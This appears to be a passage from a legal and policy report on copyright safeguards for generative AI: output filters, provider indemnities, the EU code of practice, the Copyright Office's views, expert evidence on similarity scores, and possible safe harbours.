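The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, describes other safeguards. Developers block some prompts, train models to avoid infringing outputs, add hidden instructions and filter the results. The Office cites a user's report that ChatGPT's hidden instructions prohibited pictures in the style of artists whose latest work was after 1912. That rule would exclude much art now in the public domain.

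The report concludes that none of these approaches is infallible, partly because users can bypass them and partly because the line between wanted and unwanted outputs is often subjective. It also notes that the parties in the song-lyrics suit against Anthropic agreed to a court order that requires the company to maintain its safeguards and sets out how to handle disputes about whether they work.

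### Indemnities

Providers also offer indemnities, under varying conditions, promising to defend a customer against a copyright claim and pay what a court awards. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both include one. Microsoft makes a similar promise for its Copilot products and Azure OpenAI Service, and Google Cloud does so for a list of its services.

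| Provider | Who can rely on the promise | Some ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API and Enterprise customers | Ignoring or not using relevant filters; modifying the output; using a beta service |
| Anthropic | Paying commercial customers | A claim that arises from the customer's own inputs or changes |
| Microsoft, for services that customers can configure | Customers who carry out its required measures | Having no instruction against infringement, no testing report, or a required filter switched off |
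| Google Cloud | Customers of the listed services | Not following responsible AI practices |

Small differences in indemnity wording could matter a good deal. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity only to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's modification. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" another company's products. Read literally, OpenAI's wording could leave an advertising agency without cover because it cropped a picture or placed it in a layout, even if the change had nothing to do with the claim.

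Both companies also exclude outputs that the customer knew, or should have known, were infringing. A customer who ignores a screening program's warning may therefore give the provider a reason not to pay. Skipping screening doesn't protect OpenAI's customers either, because they can also lose coverage by failing to use the filters it provides.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its configurable services to test for reproduction of other people's content, deal with any significant reproduction, and keep a report to produce if they are sued. Customers whose Azure OpenAI applications generate open-ended text must also turn on a filter for protected text. Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, describes this filter as a guard against outputs that could violate copyright. Microsoft adds no requirements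 for image generation, so a customer could meet every condition without comparing any generated picture with an earlier one.

An indemnity can pay for an infringement claim, but it doesn't assure the customer that a particular output is lawful. Anthropic's terms offer to pay claims while disclaiming any warranty of non-infringement, and the customer remains responsible for evaluating outputs, with human review where appropriate. Some vendors, such as IPsoft, give no warranty that outputs won't infringe and also exclude such claims from their indemnity. The man who posted the fox would probably not be covered if he used a personal account, since these indemnities are mainly for business customers.

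### What the EU code and the Copyright Office say

Model providers can sign the EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and to handle complaints from copyright owners. The code sets no similarity threshold, so a provider has to decide what counts as infringing before it can tell whether its safeguards work.

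COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version of the code dropped a measure aimed at memorization inside the model and relies on preventing infringing outputs instead. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter on the Act, the code had 29 signatories. Meta had not signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing doesn't protect a company from a copyright claim, because under the code's own terms adherence "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law.

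The U.S. Copyright Office considered safeguards mainly for their effect on whether training is fair use. It reasons that copying whole works for training weighs less heavily against a developer that effectively limits what its model can output. The Office drew on the Google Books case, in which Google had scanned millions of whole books but displayed at most three extracts per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked one page in ten. The Second Circuit found this to be fair use, but cautioned that revealing a coherent block of 16% of a book would raise a very different question.

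A good filter can help a developer defend its training even though it doesn't settle whether any one output infringes. The developer would still have to prove that the filter works. Meta argued in its case that nobody could use Llama to produce more than 1% of any work, and the music publishers suing Anthropic argued that its safeguards were easy to evade.

The Copyright Office left liability for infringing outputs to a planned fourth part of its AI report. Even the part on training was still a pre-publication version when the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026). A final version could persuade judges but wouldn't bind them.

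### A score in front of a jury

In an American trial, a score would normally reach the jury through an expert witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies a reliable method reliably. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists accept it. A draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

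These requirements are easiest to meet when the score is evidence of copying in fact, because an expert can test the method on outputs whose history is known and measure its error rate. Suppose it flags 95% of outputs that derive from a source work and 1% of those that don't. A flag then multiplies the odds of copying by 95. If the other evidence made copying as likely as not, the probability rises to about 99%. If the picture was one of a million that nobody had reason to suspect, and only 100 of them were copies, the probability rises to just under 1%, as in the filter example. A flag can therefore be strong evidence in a lawsuit but a weak reason for a filter to block a picture.

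The 1% false-alarm rate has to be measured on the right comparison, which is independently drawn pictures of the same subject. If the filter wrongly flags 20% of independently drawn foxes in raincoats, a flag multiplies the odds of copying by only 4.75, which raises a 50% probability to about 83%. The expert should also disclose how many outputs the plaintiff's side generated. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 500 outputs that involved no copying would produce about five flags, and a lawyer could show the jury only those five.

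On similarity, the expert could use a score in the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic comparison, but not to guide jurors in the audience comparison that follows. An error rate is harder to supply here because it depends on whose judgments count as correct. The judge could exclude the score if the program did not filter out unprotected elements, or if jurors were likely to misread it, for example by taking a similarity score of 0.93 to mean a 93% chance of infringement.

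### Could a legislature make a score decisive?

Congress defines copyright, so it could change the law to give similarity scores more weight. It has already replaced the usual comparison for sound recordings. Under section 114 of the Copyright Act, an independently made recording doesn't infringe the copyright in an earlier recording, however closely it imitates the sound.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets set conditions. Since 1998, US law has protected hosting services from damages over what users upload if, among other conditions, they remove infringing material when its owner complains. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson and colleagues suggested considering legal safe harbours for developers who use strong technical tools against infringement. Under a rule like this, the illustrator could still prove that the fox picture infringed, but the company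 might owe her nothing if it had screened properly.

Germany's 2021 law on content-sharing platforms presumes that some small, largely non-commercial uses are lawful. The limits are 15 seconds of film or audio, 160 characters of text, and 125 kilobytes for a picture. The upload must also use less than half of the work and combine that part with other content. The presumption keeps platforms from blocking these uploads automatically, but a copyright owner can still complain, and a court can still find infringement.

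Under the strongest rule, no output below a given similarity score would infringe. This would give developers a clear target and spare small companies the cost of legal review. But once the threshold was public, people could tailor text to stay below it. If the rule allowed anything without a run of 50 matching words, a program could copy a novel and change every fiftieth word, taking 98% of the text lawfully. A better measure would be harder to game, but *CopyBench* found that blocking exact matches barely reduced a model's copying of characters and events. Legislators would also be slow to fix each new weakness. Finally, such a rule might leave some adaptations unprotected, although treaties oblige the United States to protect them.

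If a screening score were conclusive, its mistakes would harm authors, especially those whose works were missing from the reference collection. There is a better case for limiting damages when a provider screens carefully, as long as an author can still have the output taken down.

### Wording the result

A screening report is most useful when it names the measure, the collection and the date. The table shows which claims different results would support and which go too far.

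| Result | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds no match | No run of 50 words matches this collection as of December 1 | This output does not infringe |
| A character detector finds nothing | The detector recognised none of the 201 characters it covers | This picture contains no protected character |
| A test of 100,000 outputs finds three long matches | About 3 in 100,000 outputs to prompts like these contained a long match | The system doesn't reproduce protected text |
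| A filter flags the fox picture | The picture scored above the threshold against this drawing, and someone should compare them | The picture infringes the drawing |
| The customer has an indemnity | The provider will pay certain claims if the customer meets its conditions | The provider has cleared this output |
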